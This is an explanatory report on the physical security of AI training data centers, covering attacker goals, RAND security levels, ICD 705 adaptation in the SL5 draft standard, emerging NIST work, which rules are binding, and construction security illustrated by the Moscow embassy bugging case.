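# Physical security of AI training data centers: construction controls, perimeter openings and intrusion detection

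## AI training sites, what attackers want from them, and how secure facilities are built

An AI training data center is a building or campus that houses the specialised chips companies use to train large AI models. Its physical security consists of the walls, doors, alarms, guards and construction rules that keep unauthorised people and devices away from the chips and their power and cooling equipment. Operators have long locked and guarded their server rooms, but since 2024 several research groups have argued that the largest training sites may attract foreign intelligence services. Some of these groups want operators to adopt building rules from the US government's secure facilities. Those rules protect secrets inside rooms. A training site has such secrets too, but much of its machinery is outdoors, as at a heavy industrial plant.

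### From the grid connection to the rack

Power reaches the site from the transmission grid through one or more substations, where transformers lower the voltage to a level that cables can carry around the campus. *Scalable Reference Electrical Architectures for Modern Data Centers* (Challa, Zhou and Jhala, 2026) sets out a generic design for the electrical system beyond the substations, dividing the site into repeating units called power pods. In its worked example, each pod feeds 2.5 megawatts (MW) of computing equipment and has its own transformer, a standby generator, four battery-backed power supplies and twelve distribution units that feed the racks. The pod's transformer typically lowers the voltage to 480 volts, according to *Grid Integration of AI Data Centers* (2026). When the grid fails, the batteries carry the load for the few seconds that the generator needs to start.

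In this planning model, a 500 MW site has 200 pods in 34 data halls, so it needs 200 generators, 800 battery-backed supplies and 2,400 distribution units. Real sites differ, but the model gives a fair idea of how much equipment needs cables through walls and technicians with tools.

Nearly all of that electricity ends up as heat. Pumps and pipes carry the heat through exchangers to chillers or cooling towers outside. A standard rack is a tall metal frame that holds roughly 8 to 12 server chassis, according to *Measurement of Generative AI Workload Power Profiles* (2026). Racks that draw more than 100 kilowatts need liquid cooling, according to Help Net Security's *AI sovereignty makes data centers strategic targets for cyber operations*, so on a modern site the pipes also run into the halls.

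Training spreads one job across many racks, so the links between racks matter almost as much as the chips. According to Microsoft's *Inside the world's most powerful AI datacenter* (2025), the company's Fairwater site in Wisconsin has racks on two storeys to shorten the distances between them, and its network joins tens of thousands of chips into a single machine. Network rooms hold the switches and the points where fibre leaves the building. Administrators usually manage the machines over a second, smaller network. *Accelerating AI Data Center Security*, a report by the think tank IAPS, lists both networks among the routes by which a stolen model could leave.

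Offices on the campus serve operators, guards and maintenance staff, while most of the researchers work elsewhere. Lisa Thiergart co-leads the Security Level 5 Task Force, a non-profit that drafts security rules for AI companies. In the conference talk *Security*, Thiergart (2025) thought it would be extremely hard to get leading engineers to move to the desert to work beside the machines. Some of what a company wants to protect will therefore be in a city office, outside the defenses around its data halls.

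As for size, Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks these sites from satellite images and permits, gave three sites the following capacities in November 2026:

- Colossus 2, SpaceXAI's site in Memphis: 1,246 MW
- New Carlisle, Indiana, which Amazon owns and Anthropic uses: 1,037 MW
- Stargate Abilene in Texas, which Oracle owns and OpenAI uses: 824 MW

The city of San Diego, for comparison, draws about 800 MW on average. The data center figures are estimates and cover computing equipment only. Cooling and other overhead add 20 to 50 percent, while average consumption is 60 to 80 percent of capacity. Epoch AI's *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* (2026) puts about four in five of the estimates within a factor of 1.4 of the true value. That page, from early November, still listed Colossus 2 at 946 MW.

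Sites also grow while they operate. Epoch AI estimates that Fairwater Wisconsin has 369 MW in place out of a planned 2,263 MW, with completion due in 2028, so builders will work next to running machines for years. Owners also cannot hide these sites. Epoch AI's *Methodology* describes how its analysts identify AI data centers from above by their cooling units, rows of generators and substations. Local permit files, many of them public, can supply the address and even blueprints.

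### What an attacker could take or break

Model weights are the numbers that a model learns in training, and they hold most of the value of a training run. RAND, a US research organisation, started much of this discussion with its 2024 report *Securing AI Model Weights*. The report focuses on weights because a thief who has them can run the model without the developer's restrictions and without repeating the training. The weights' large size helps defenders, because nobody can memorise terabytes of data and, as IAPS points out, moving that much data unnoticed is harder than moving a document.

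Algorithms, by contrast, get little protection from thick walls around a data hall. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026), also from RAND, defines them as the techniques and design know-how that make training cheaper or models better. Between 2012 and 2023, such improvements halved the computing power needed for a given level of performance about every eight months. A stolen technique can serve a rival for several generations of models, and a researcher can explain some techniques in a short conversation.

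Encryption keys are tiny, but a thief who steals a drive of encrypted weights cannot use the weights without the key. A skilled attacker can sometimes reconstruct a key without touching the machine, by picking up the signals that electrical equipment gives off.

Attackers may also target the hardware. Epoch AI's cost model assumes $38 billion for each gigawatt of computing capacity, including $26 billion for servers and networking. Power equipment may take longer to replace than the servers. Challa and colleagues describe long manufacturing lead times for large transformers, switchgear and generators.

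A site's running time is the asset people most easily overlook, because it can't be stolen. Thiergart argued in her talk that once AI systems do much of the research on their successors, rival states will have a growing reason to sabotage each other's sites, because a leader who loses weeks or months might never catch up. She conceded that nobody knows how long the delay would have to be. Her argument depends on automated research accelerating very quickly, but even if it doesn't, any long outage at such a costly site would be expensive.

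RAND's 2024 report lists 38 ways of getting at weights, in nine categories. Seven of the 38 fall under unauthorised physical access, and they run from placing a portable device to armed break-in and military takeover. The attacks that need somebody on or near the site come down to a few kinds:

- **Removing storage.** The attacker leaves with drives or whole devices. Encryption decides whether this yields anything.
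- **Planting a device.** The intruder has to get in only once, because the device stays behind. RAND mentions a commercially available USB cable, priced at $180, that gives its owner full remote control of a computer.
- **Tampering with hardware.** This can happen on site, or earlier. IAPS is concerned about cables, cooling parts and power systems that arrive with a backdoor already inside, in which case the victim's own contractors carry the attack through the gate.
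- **Damaging plant.** The equipment outdoors is easiest to reach, and the attacker may not need to enter at all, as the Iranian attacks on Amazon data centers in the Gulf showed in March 2026.

Listening for stray signals belongs partly in this group, since the attacker generally has to be close by or have left a sensor there.

### Five security levels and the attackers they assume

RAND sorted attackers into five classes by the people, time and money they have, and defined a security level (SL) to match each class. The table lists the attacker for each level and the main physical measures in RAND's benchmark. Each level includes the measures of the levels below it.

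| Level | Attacker | Physical measures |
|---|---|---|
| SL1 | One person with limited skills, several days, up to $1,000 | Whatever a cloud provider's data centers already have |
| SL2 | One capable professional, several weeks, up to $10,000 | Guards, entry for authorised people only, a visitor log |
| SL3 | Ten experienced professionals, several months, up to $1 million; or a malicious insider | Guards or locks at all times, frequent sweeps for intruders, routine sweeps for planted devices |
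| SL4 | 100 specialists with state backing, a year, up to $10 million | More guards and electronic surveillance, a log of all access, no devices near the weights |
| SL5 | 1,000 specialists whose skills are years ahead of public knowledge, several years, up to $1 billion | Much heavier guarding, supervision of everyone who enters, rigorous inspection of devices |

The top two levels, SL4 and SL5, differ largely in how much priority the attacker gives the target. The leading cyber powers can each run more than 100 SL4-type operations a year, but only a handful at the SL5 scale. A company therefore needs SL5 only if it expects a major state to rank its site among that state's few most important targets. *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026), a preliminary draft from the task force, makes that assumption and adopts RAND's figures for such an attack of 1,000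 experts, years of work and up to $1 billion. The standard is meant chiefly for a laboratory close to automating its own AI research.

These levels are based on expert judgement. RAND interviewed about 30 specialists, and nobody has tested a data center against a billion-dollar operation. The specialists largely agreed on SL1 and SL2 but disagreed more about the higher levels. Some thought the SL3 measures would suffice against everyone, and others thought no system could seriously hinder a leading state. RAND's wording reflects this disagreement. It says that an SL4 system "can likely thwart" most attacks of its class, but that an SL5 system "could plausibly be claimed" to do so. RAND also judged in 2024 that nobody could yet achieve SL5. Thiergart informally estimated in May 2025 that most leading laboratories were between SL2 and SL3. Companies do not publish such assessments, and that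 estimate is now well over a year old.

### Layers that deter, detect, delay and respond

Security planners divide physical protection into four tasks: deterrence, detection, delay and response. Fences, lights and visible guards deter intruders, though they work better on thieves who can choose an easier building than on a state that wants this one. Sensors, cameras and alert staff detect intruders; walls, doors and locks delay them; and guards respond. The tasks depend on one another, so money spent on one can be wasted if another fails. A strong door gives the guards no extra time if nobody knows that an intruder is working on it, and an alarm won't prevent a theft if the guards are too far away. To stop an intruder, the barriers that remain after the first alarm must hold for longer than the guards take to arrive.

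Planners then repeat these tasks in rings, which on a training campus might be the outer fence, the building, a controlled corridor, the data hall and the locked rack. Thiergart and colleagues call this Security in Depth and say it is meant to raise the chance of noticing an intruder before that person reaches the Red Zone, their term for the hardened area where protected information may exist.

Security layers multiply protection only if they fail independently. If each layer stops nine attempts in ten, one attempt in a hundred gets past two independent layers, and one in ten thousand gets past four. But if the same badge opens the doors at two layers, or the same bribed guard watches both, the second layer adds almost nothing and about one attempt in ten gets through. This is presumably why RAND asks for *independent* layers, with two at SL3, four at SL4 and eight at SL5. Outdoor equipment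 is harder to protect this way, since a cooling tower may have only the fence between it and the road.

### SCIFs, ICD 705 and accreditation

The strictest US rules for secure buildings apply to sensitive compartmented information facilities (SCIFs), which are rooms or buildings where officials may store, discuss and process the most closely held US intelligence. Intelligence Community Directive 705 (ICD 705) governs how agencies build and approve SCIFs. The Office of the Director of National Intelligence publishes it with technical specifications.

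ICD 705's requirements are meant to stop people from seeing, overhearing or carrying away secrets. Walls, floor and ceiling must form one continuous barrier. The barrier must also muffle speech, which matters in a briefing room but very little in a noisy server hall. Alarms cover the entry points and the interior, and guards must arrive sooner when secret material is stored in the open than when it is locked in approved containers. Where the risk calls for it, shielding contains electronic signals from equipment.

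Much of this also applies to the theft of weights and keys, which are secrets kept inside a room. It applies poorly to the loss of running time, because even a perfect SCIF stops working if someone destroys the transformer outside. Thiergart and colleagues recognise this gap and apply only a subset of ICD 705, which depends on whether an operator fears only the theft of weights and keys, or also sabotage and the theft of algorithms. They add that SL5 may require an updated version of the directive, with supplements for AI data centers.

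A SCIF must be accredited before it opens, which means an official formally decides that it meets the standard. A government agency must first need the facility and sponsor it. The accrediting official then reviews the design and the construction security plan, which sets out who may see the drawings, who may work on site and how the builders check materials. When the work is complete, the official examines the facility and its paperwork and grants or refuses approval. Approval can lapse or come with conditions, so the owner has to keep the facility as the official found it.

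A private AI company usually has no such official. Thiergart and colleagues give the role to the company's own chief security officer or site security manager, and replace government clearances with vetting run by the company. A company can then use the system without the government's permission, but it loses the part of accreditation that is hardest to imitate, which is the independence of the person who can refuse approval. That person now works for the company, which loses money while the building stands empty.

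### The case that attackers will come another way

Many people in the field doubt that a break-in is the most likely way to steal an AI model. Help Net Security, reporting on a study by researchers at the University of Maryland and Sandia National Laboratories, concluded that the methods an adversary would try first "sit largely in the cyber domain". The study uses a qualitative model, so this conclusion is a judgement, not a measured rate. It is sensible, though, because a remote intruder does not risk arrest on site, and a state that has already built its hacking tools can use them on another target at little extra cost.

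Insiders are another threat that experts often name. The 20 specialists whom Brass-Gershovich and colleagues consulted ranked human intelligence, which includes recruitment, bribery and careless talk, as the top threat to algorithms. RAND's interviewees agreed that insiders were a significant risk to model weights, but their views on physical attacks varied a good deal. Walls do not keep out people who work behind them, and Thiergart gives the example of a Google engineer who left with more than 500 documents on chip design.

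Known cases are an imperfect guide, since RAND's government interviewees said the great majority of top-level state operations never become public. Even if the doubters are right about today's attackers, physical measures do several things that software cannot.

Attackers go where the defence is weakest, and RAND found that strong defences against one category of attack do not make up for a gap in another. As a company's network security improves, physical entry becomes more attractive to attackers. Thiergart and colleagues would disconnect the training network from the outside world entirely. A hacker abroad would then need a person or a piece of equipment to cross the perimeter, so the building's entrance would become part of the network's boundary.

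Doors also constrain insiders if the access rules are strict enough. The same draft requires two authorised people to be present in a Red Zone at all times, and a continuous escort for anyone without the highest level of vetting. An employee can still betray the company under these rules, but would find it hard to get time alone with a rack. The chips offer limited protection because the makers' security designs for commercial AI accelerators don't cover physical attacks, so the facility has to keep attackers from reaching them.

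A company at SL2 whose staff reuse passwords would gain more from fixing that than from hardening its building. RAND generally advises organisations to complete one level before paying for the next, except for measures that take years to put in place, which a company may have to begin early if it expects to need them. IAPS notes that security features are simpler and cheaper to include when a data center is first built than to add later, and some have to be included from the start.

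## Which security standards apply to AI data centers, and what force they have

A company that wants security built in from the start has to give its architects and builders a document to follow. It can use commercial standards for ordinary data centers or one of several drafts written in 2026 for AI sites. The commercial standards are finished and widely used, but most let the operator decide how strong an attacker to plan for. Some of the AI drafts assume the attacker is a hostile state, but companies don't have to follow them.

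### Standards for ordinary data centers

ISO/IEC 22237-6 is the security part of the international standard for data center buildings. It sorts the spaces on a site into four protection classes according to who may enter. Class 1 is open or partly open to the public, class 2 admits all authorised staff and visitors, class 3 admits only specified people, and class 4 admits only specified staff who need to be there. The owner assigns the classes after a risk assessment. A bank's server room and a gigawatt training hall can both be class 4, so you can't tell from the class whether either would keep out an intelligence service.

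TIA-942, from the US-based Telecommunications Industry Association, rates data centers from 1 to 4. The ratings mostly measure how well a site keeps running when equipment fails or needs maintenance, but higher ratings also have stricter requirements for access control and cameras. A site with the top rating can keep running after losing a power or cooling path. That gives some protection against sabotage, but an attacker who understands the site can damage both paths at once, which accidents rarely do.

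Many US operators also work from SP 800-53, a catalogue of security controls published by the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). Many of the controls have blanks for the organisation to fill in. One of them requires access vestibules, which are small rooms with interlocking doors that stop one person from following another inside, at locations the organisation chooses. An operator can therefore meet the control with a single vestibule in the lobby or with one at every hall. In the SL5 standard, Thiergart and colleagues specify the locations as all entry and exit points of a Red Zone.

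In the UK, the National Protective Security Authority and the National Cyber Security Centre publish joint guidance on data center security. It covers the choice of site, the perimeter, the data halls, staff, suppliers and the rooms where network carriers connect. The guidance is advisory, and owners use their own risk assessments to decide how much of it to adopt.

The newest commercial document, the Security Industry Association's *Data Center Security Principles* (2026), sets out twelve short principles. One is that security staff should be involved before the company buys land or signs a lease. Another is that owners should choose the less disruptive of two measures that offer equal protection at equal cost. The principles contain no measurable thresholds, such as how long a wall must hold or how soon guards must arrive. The association's advisory board plans to follow them with more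 detailed best practices.

One of the association's twelve principles is to use fewer vendors and equipment brands, because a simpler system is easier to maintain and has fewer weak points. Thiergart and colleagues instead want a diverse supply base where feasible, and they require two encryption devices from different suppliers on each link between sites. The better choice depends on the assumed attacker. The association's advice is sound against ordinary criminals, but a state that can corrupt a supplier gains a great deal if the whole site relies on that supplier's products.

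The Foundation for American Innovation's *Data Center Security Standards for AI* (2026) analyzes gaps in the most widely used standards, including SP 800-53 and the information-security standard ISO/IEC 27001. It concludes that none of them was designed for AI training. Most of the gaps it identifies concern networks, firmware and saved copies of the model. On the physical side, it finds that data center standards rarely require enough control of emanations outside classified settings. It recommends keeping a proven catalogue such as SP 800-53 and adding an overlay, a supplement that sets values the catalogue leaves open and adds requirements for one kind of site.

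The analysis assumes that one company owns the site and is its only user. At New Carlisle, however, Amazon owns the site and Anthropic uses it. At sites like this, the two companies have to agree on who chooses the standard and who pays for it.

A specification from ETSI, a European standards body, explicitly covers AI data centers. Its core services, as listed in Help Net Security's *ETSI sets security requirements for AI data centers and cloud platforms*, are all digital, such as encryption, secure logging and the isolation of one customer's chips from another's. One of them, which lets a training run resume after a failure, would also help after physical sabotage.

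### The SL5 standard

RAND's five security levels describe how well protected something is. RAND calls its related scale for algorithms "descriptive rather than prescriptive", but architects need requirements to build from. Thiergart and colleagues set out to write them for the top level. Their task force, founded in March 2025, is a project inside a US charity, according to the Institute for Security and Technology's *The Security Level 5 Taskforce*. Six people wrote the standard, working with a technical group of about 100 people from AI laboratories, government and data center companies. The acknowledgements name senior security staff at Anthropic and OpenAI and a former cybersecurity director of the US National Security Agency, and note that contributing does not imply endorsement.

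The SL5 standard is meant to enable AI laboratories to reach SL5 by 2028 or 2029, and to switch to it within six months of deciding to. Laboratories cannot rebuild a campus in six months, so the first draft covers only what takes years to prepare, such as buildings, hardware and staff vetting. The draft is an overlay on NIST SP 800-53, with a separate section for building requirements that have no equivalent there.

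The SL5 Task Force published version 0.1 of its standard in March 2026. According to *About the SL5 Task Force and this standard* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026), the task force updated it on 4 June without changing the version number. The building requirements in its *ICD 705 Facility Requirements* are the same as in the March version.

The standard divides a site into Red Zones and Black Zones. A Red Zone is a hardened area where systems may store or process protected information, and any machine with network access to that information must be inside one. A Black Zone has no network path to the information, though it may be in the same building. One protected network can join Red Zones in different cities, including offices. A laboratory whose researchers work in San Francisco would therefore have to build a Red Zone there, under the same rules as the data halls.

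A cooling plant or substation with no link to the protected network fits the definition of a Black Zone, even if the training run would stop without it. The standard's objectives include keeping critical assets available, and it mentions perimeter fencing as an outer layer, but its construction rules apply to the Red Zone.

Inside a Red Zone, a smaller area called a Weight Enclave holds the systems that work directly on protected models. These systems run only approved, cryptographically signed software. A physical limit on outgoing bandwidth is meant to keep a thief from sending out the weights even if other defenses fail. Each enclave must stay within one facility, and larger transfers travel on encrypted drives. The paper acknowledges that this may rule out training one model across distant sites.

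For construction, the standard adopts "an applicable subset" of ICD 705, chosen according to the threats a company fears. However, the standard lists the building requirements without sorting them by threat. Soundproofing is on the list, for example, even though it does little to protect model weights in a data hall. An architect who wants to leave it out has to justify that without help from the text.

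The SL5 Task Force's *Open Questions* page listed the same five physical security questions in June as in March. Three of them are how to classify Red Zones for emanations, how much shielding racks need, and how to isolate power, cooling and fire suppression that several Red Zones share. The technical sections on openings and leaking signals discuss these three.

The task force has also not decided whether a Weight Enclave needs its own rack, its own room or its own building. Training requires direct access to weights, so a run that fills a site puts nearly all of its computing racks inside the enclave. At 100 kW a rack, a 500 MW site has about 5,000 racks, and the draft would require a shielded enclosure for each one that handles a protected model. A developer who starts construction before the task force decides may build halls with the wrong layout.

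### When the company approves its own building

The fifth question, which Thiergart and colleagues raise but don't answer, is whether certification by the company's own security chief "provides meaningful security assurance compared to government accreditation". The doubt is serious because the company also vets its own staff under this system. If managers are in a hurry, both checks can weaken at once, and nobody outside the company would necessarily find out.

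A company without a government sponsor can't get a SCIF accredited, so the realistic alternative to self-accreditation may be no formal approval. Naming one officer as responsible is better than that. Self-accreditation also lets a company start work now and seek an outside review later, provided that the builders keep their records, because an inspector can't easily check what is inside the walls once they are closed.

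Outside auditors are another option, and owners already hire them to certify TIA-942 ratings. An auditor who can refuse a certificate is more independent than an employee, though the company still pays for the audit. Commercial auditors may also know little about how foreign intelligence services work. Thiergart and colleagues recognise a similar limit in staff vetting and suggest that companies may need classified contracts, information sharing or new legal powers to involve the government.

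### What NIST and its partners are preparing

In July 2026 NIST held a two-day workshop on AI data center security, where several groups presented work in progress. The programme (NIST, 2026) lists a talk on AI705 by Luis Cosio, who co-wrote the SL5 standard. The talk's title describes AI705 as an overlay on ICD 705 for secure work areas and protection against emanations at frontier AI data centers. This looks like the supplement that the SL5 standard said might be necessary. The title does not mention power or cooling plant, so outdoor equipment probably still falls under other rules.

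An official from the Office of the Director of National Intelligence, which publishes ICD 705, gave the opening remarks. That shows interest but does not amount to approval of AI705. ICD 705 is also being modernised, according to the Security Industry Association's *Modernizing the Secure Area* (2026), which reports that most companies spent much of 2025 reviewing which of their secure areas to keep and invest in. AI705 therefore adds to a text that may soon change.

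Jair Aguirre of RAND presented the RAND SL3 Standard at the same workshop. Thiergart estimated in May 2025 that most leading laboratories were between SL2 and SL3. If that is still true, an SL3 standard describes the next step for most of them, while SL5 is a plan for the few that expect to become a top target of a major state. The programme lists only the title and speaker, so it does not show how RAND turned SL3 into requirements.

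NIST's SP 800-239, *AI Data Center Security Analysis* (Guo and Tomlinson, 2026), compares AI data centers with the supercomputers used in science, for which NIST already has a security overlay. It is an initial public draft and was open for comment from 27 July to 25 September 2026. A law firm's alert, *A New Framework for AI Data Center Security* (2026), presents the draft as carrying out the Trump administration's AI Action Plan, which called for technical standards for high-security AI data centers.

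The draft covers the computing environment, meaning the systems that people use to run, manage and store AI work. It leaves out the site perimeter, the building, the control systems for power and cooling, the supply chain and the staff. Guo and Tomlinson then use "AI data center" and "AI data center computing environment" interchangeably, so readers could easily misunderstand the draft's scope. An operator could follow every recommendation for an "AI data center" without having a fence. The draft's four zones divide the machines by function, into computing, storage, access and management, and are unrelated to Red and Black Zones.

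Guo and Tomlinson leave the missing parts to "a correlative initiative", but their introduction gives no title or date for it. Tomlinson, who works at NIST's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), gave a talk at the workshop called "AI Data Center Security Standard Framework" and chaired the session on construction and physical security. Staff from the Department of War's supercomputing programme led a discussion of facilities. This suggests that CAISI will have a large part in the rules for buildings. As of July, NIST had published a detailed draft for the computers but had only held talks and discussions about the buildings around them.

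### Adapting ICD 705 or designing a new facility

The SL5 standard and AI705 each adapt an existing rulebook. This helps because builders and inspectors already know ICD 705, and companies that already use SP 800-53 can see what an overlay adds. But the approach also carries over old assumptions. ICD 705 was written for rooms where people read and discuss secrets, whereas a data hall is more like a factory, with a few technicians and a constant flow of parts.

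In their conference slides, *Roadmap to Secure Data Centers*, Comer (of RAND) and Young (2026) argue for designing data centers from scratch, saying that adding controls to a general-purpose facility "has limited upside". They describe an exercise based on STPA, an engineering method that begins with the losses an owner cannot accept. The team listed the steps that a generic data center performs, removed every step and feature it could do without, and set limits on the rest.

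The exercise led to a very restricted facility with custom, special-purpose equipment, fixed software and no networking. Few people work on site, and only limited physical supplies come in. In exchange, users accept delays and interruptions. The reasoning is attractive because nobody has to guard doors or network ports that the design leaves out.

RAND's *Highly Secure Inference Data Centers* (August 2026) develops the idea into an architecture. Inference means running a finished model to get answers, as opposed to training one. The proposed facility is divided into strictly separated parts and uses data diodes, which let information pass in only one direction. Its designers would use mathematical proofs to check that critical components behave as specified. RAND says that operators could build such a facility today with proven technology. In 2024 it judged that nobody could yet achieve SL5,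 but the new claim is about a much narrower kind of site.

Most of the restrictions that make the design convincing would be hard to accept in training:

- **Fixed software:** Researchers change their code often. The SL5 standard deals with this by letting them run experiments on the wider protected network, outside the Weight Enclave.
- **Few people on site:** A large training campus has thousands of pieces of power equipment to maintain, in addition to the racks, and builders may be at work next door.
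- **Interrupted service:** A training run can pause and continue from a saved copy, so delay is tolerable in principle. But an owner loses money whenever such expensive equipment stands idle.

RAND accepts that these limits make the design less widely applicable and recommends it for national security, emergency response and pilot projects. A laboratory could train a model in an adapted ICD 705 facility and then serve it from one built to RAND's design, but the weights would exist first at the training site, where a thief could steal them.

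The two approaches also overlap. A Weight Enclave's minimal signed software and restricted output follow much the same logic as RAND's design, and the building around it follows ICD 705. This combination currently looks like the more practical choice for training sites. The evidence for both approaches is thin, and none of it comes from a test against an attacker. Comer and Young quote an executive who found their method useful, and RAND is still urging others to begin detailed design and prototyping.

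### What is binding

The table compares the documents. Any description of the attacker or scope for AI705 or RAND's SL3 standard is based on the title of the talk.

| Document | Written by | Attacker assumed | Scope | Force |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ISO/IEC 22237-6 | ISO and IEC | Owner decides | Security of data center buildings | Voluntary |
| TIA-942 | Telecommunications Industry Association | Mainly equipment failure | Building, power, cooling and cabling | Voluntary, with outside certification |
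| SP 800-53 | NIST | Organisation decides | Information systems, including physical controls | Binding for US federal systems |
| UK guidance | UK security authorities | Owner decides | Whole site, staff and suppliers | Advice |
| SIA principles | Security Industry Association | Owner decides | Physical security in general | Advice |
| ETSI specification | ETSI | Attacks on AI systems and data | Digital protection | Voluntary |
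| ICD 705 | US intelligence leadership | Foreign intelligence services | Rooms that hold intelligence secrets | Binding for US intelligence agencies and their contractors |
| SL5 standard 0.1 | SL5 Task Force | 1,000 specialists with up to $1 billion | Red Zones, networks, hardware and staff | Voluntary draft |
| AI705 | SL5 Task Force | States | Secure work areas and emanations | Presented in July 2026 |
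| RAND SL3 Standard | RAND | Ten professionals, or an insider | AI security at SL3 | Presented in July 2026 |
| SP 800-239 | NIST, including CAISI | Threats to computing systems | Computing environment only | Draft, voluntary outside government |
| Secure inference design | RAND | The most capable states | Inference sites | Research proposal |

Only two of the US documents, ICD 705 and SP 800-53, are binding, and both apply because of government information. ICD 705 applies to a private company when an agency sponsors a secure facility there. SP 800-53 applies to cloud providers that sell to federal agencies, which meet its controls through a federal authorisation programme. Training its own model for commercial use does not by itself subject a company to either standard.

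European law comes closer to covering the building. Article 55 of the EU's AI Act legally requires developers who offer the most capable general-purpose models in the EU to provide adequate cybersecurity for the models and their physical infrastructure. However, "adequate" doesn't specify construction details such as wall thickness.

California's 2025 law on frontier AI, SB 53, requires large developers to publish and follow a framework that describes, among other things, how they secure unreleased model weights. The law does not specify a building standard, but if a developer promised in its framework to meet the SL5 standard, which is a voluntary draft, the state could enforce that commitment.

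Export rules can impose conditions on sites abroad. In 2024 the US Commerce Department created a programme that let approved foreign data centers receive advanced chips without a separate licence for each shipment, after a review that included physical security. A purely domestic site doesn't need an export licence, so this kind of rule doesn't bind it. Private contracts can bind domestic sites. For example, a laboratory that leases a hall can write a standard into the lease and claim damages if the owner ignores it, though such terms are rarely public.

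Several groups want the US government to go further. American Security Project's *Securing U.S. AI Infrastructure* (2026) calls for a single federal framework to replace the patchwork of state and sector rules. The advocacy group ARI (2026) wants the government to designate the AI sector as critical infrastructure. The UK gave data centers that status in September 2024, giving operators more government help to prepare for and recover from incidents. The designation did not itself set rules for walls or alarms, so a US designation might also need a standard.

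Senator Mark Warner put forward a package of legislative proposals on 21 July 2026. According to King & Spalding's *From Voluntary Engagement to Mandatory Access* (2026), it includes new rules for frontier models and data centers. No operator has to follow these rules unless Congress passes them.

RAND has outlined four ways to give AI security standards more force. The government could enforce a standard on high-risk developers, or make compliance a condition of selling AI to federal agencies. An industry consortium could certify companies that comply, or companies could regulate themselves with more help and intelligence from the government. The federal sales condition would probably be the easiest to introduce, because agencies already buy cloud services this way, but it would not cover a laboratory that keeps its best model for internal research. Thiergart and colleagues wrote the SL5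 standard for this kind of laboratory, and only direct enforcement would require it to let an outsider decide whether its building meets the standard.

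## Security during design and construction

Whoever approves a secure building, whether a government official or the company's own security chief, has to trust work that is no longer visible. If a worker hides a device in a wall and a plasterer covers it, the fence, guards and alarms are unlikely to catch it because it is already inside. A device hidden in a power unit also has a permanent electricity supply, so it can keep working for years.

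A device hidden during construction would have less to collect at an AI site than at an embassy. A microphone in a data hall would record mostly fan noise, and a hidden transmitter would have difficulty sending out the model weights. But a transmitter could leak encryption keys, and a microphone in the researchers' offices could pick up discussions of algorithms. A corrupt builder could also install a conduit that isn't on the drawings, or build a weak point into the cooling system for later use.

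### The US embassy in Moscow and the African Union headquarters

The United States found out how hard such devices are to remove when it built a new embassy in Moscow. Under a 1972 agreement, Soviet workers began building the structure of the office building in 1979. Soviet factories cast much of the concrete off site, where American inspectors could not watch. US officials expected to find and remove any listening devices later. In 1985, after inspectors found devices in the structure, the United States sent the Soviet workers away and stopped construction. The devices were part of the concrete frame, so nobody could be sure of removing them all without taking the building apart.

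President Reagan recommended demolishing the building in 1988. In December 1991 Vadim Bakatin, then head of the KGB, gave the US ambassador plans of the devices, but American officials could not be certain that the plans were complete. The US eventually replaced the top two floors with four secure ones, using American workers and materials shipped from the United States. The building opened in 2000, about 21 years after construction began.

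The second case is much less certain. China paid for the African Union (AU) headquarters in Addis Ababa, which a Chinese state company built and which opened in January 2012. In January 2018 the French newspaper *Le Monde*, citing anonymous sources inside the AU, reported that the building's computers had sent data to servers in Shanghai every night for five years, and that a later search had found microphones in desks and walls. It also reported that the AU had already replaced its servers. China's ambassador to the AU called the report absurd, and the chair of the AU Commission said the allegations were false. The dispute has never been settled in public.

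The Moscow case is the stronger evidence because the KGB itself confirmed the devices. In both cases, however, a foreign state controlled or supplied the builders. An AI company in Texas picks its own contractors, so a foreign service would have to recruit a worker or corrupt a supplier. That is harder, though probably not beyond the 1,000-person operation assumed in the SL5 standard.

### The construction security plan

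US rules now try to prevent a repeat of the Moscow embassy bugging by controlling construction projects from the start. Most of the detail is in the National Counterintelligence and Security Center's *Technical Specifications for Construction and Management of Sensitive Compartmented Information Facilities* (2021), the manual that accompanies Intelligence Community Directive (ICD) 705. Under the manual, a site security manager writes the construction security plan and inspects the work, and the accrediting official approves the plan and later the building. *ICS 705-1*, a standard that ranks between the directive and the manual, makes the site security manager the single point of contact for security on the project.

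**Need and site.** The manual calls for the two to agree on security before anyone designs the building, orders materials or signs contracts. They assess the likely attackers, including the building's other occupants and its neighbours. *UFC 4-010-05* (2023), the US Defense Department's building criteria for SCIFs, adds that a military command must first show that no existing SCIF would do. In large buildings, it calls for placing the most secure rooms in the centre, on an upper floor or in the basement, and keeping general utilities outside them. Planners also draft the security plan at this stage so they can budget for it.

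The agency may not award a construction contract until the official has approved the plan. The contract documents should be specific. SAME's *Concept to Clearance* (2026), a set of slides from a society of military engineers, advises telling contractors to "build to the drawings" rather than to ICD 705. A contractor who receives only the directive has to interpret it, and may choose the least expensive interpretation.

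**Drawings.** DoD forbids planners to label a SCIF on planning or construction documents. With the security manager's approval, they can call it a "controlled area" or something equally vague. If a drawing identifies a SCIF, nobody may send it over the internet without encryption. A note that links an emanations weakness to a particular address is classified.

**Firms, workers and materials.** Here the rules depend heavily on where the building is, as the table shows.

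| Control | Inside the US | Outside the US |
|---|---|---|
| Construction firms and workers | US firms, with US citizens or mainly permanent residents; others only with documented safeguards | US firms with US citizens; some exceptions, with safeguards |
| Finish work, such as closing and sealing walls | No general clearance rule | Secret or Top Secret clearance, depending on the local threat |
| Surveillance technicians | Not required | Required unless cleared contractors do the work |
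| Guards and badges at the site | The plan decides | Required |
| Buying, shipping and storing materials | No general rules | Detailed rules |

Surveillance technicians, who hold Top Secret clearances, watch uncleared workers. They are trained in both surveillance and the building trades, so they can recognise a pipe that doesn't belong. Outside the US, they watch workers run utility lines across the secure perimeter and fill trenches, because these are the last chances to see what is underground. In countries with a high technical threat, they start earlier, when work begins on the rooms next to the SCIF. Uncleared workers supply fingerprints where local law allows, and the names of all workers go into the accreditation file. If a worker leaves in unusual circumstances, the manager has to report it.

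The overseas rules for materials rely partly on random selection. An intelligence service can tamper with a sheet of wallboard only if it knows which sheet will go into the secure room. Cleared buyers may therefore pick some materials at random from general building stock, up to 35 percent in lower-threat countries and 25 percent in higher-threat ones, or more if someone can inspect each item. When they buy something locally that nobody can inspect, they choose from several suppliers without advance notice, don't say what it is for, and take it off the shelf. The National Counterintelligence and Security Center also warns them not to return to the same shop so often that the pattern becomes obvious.

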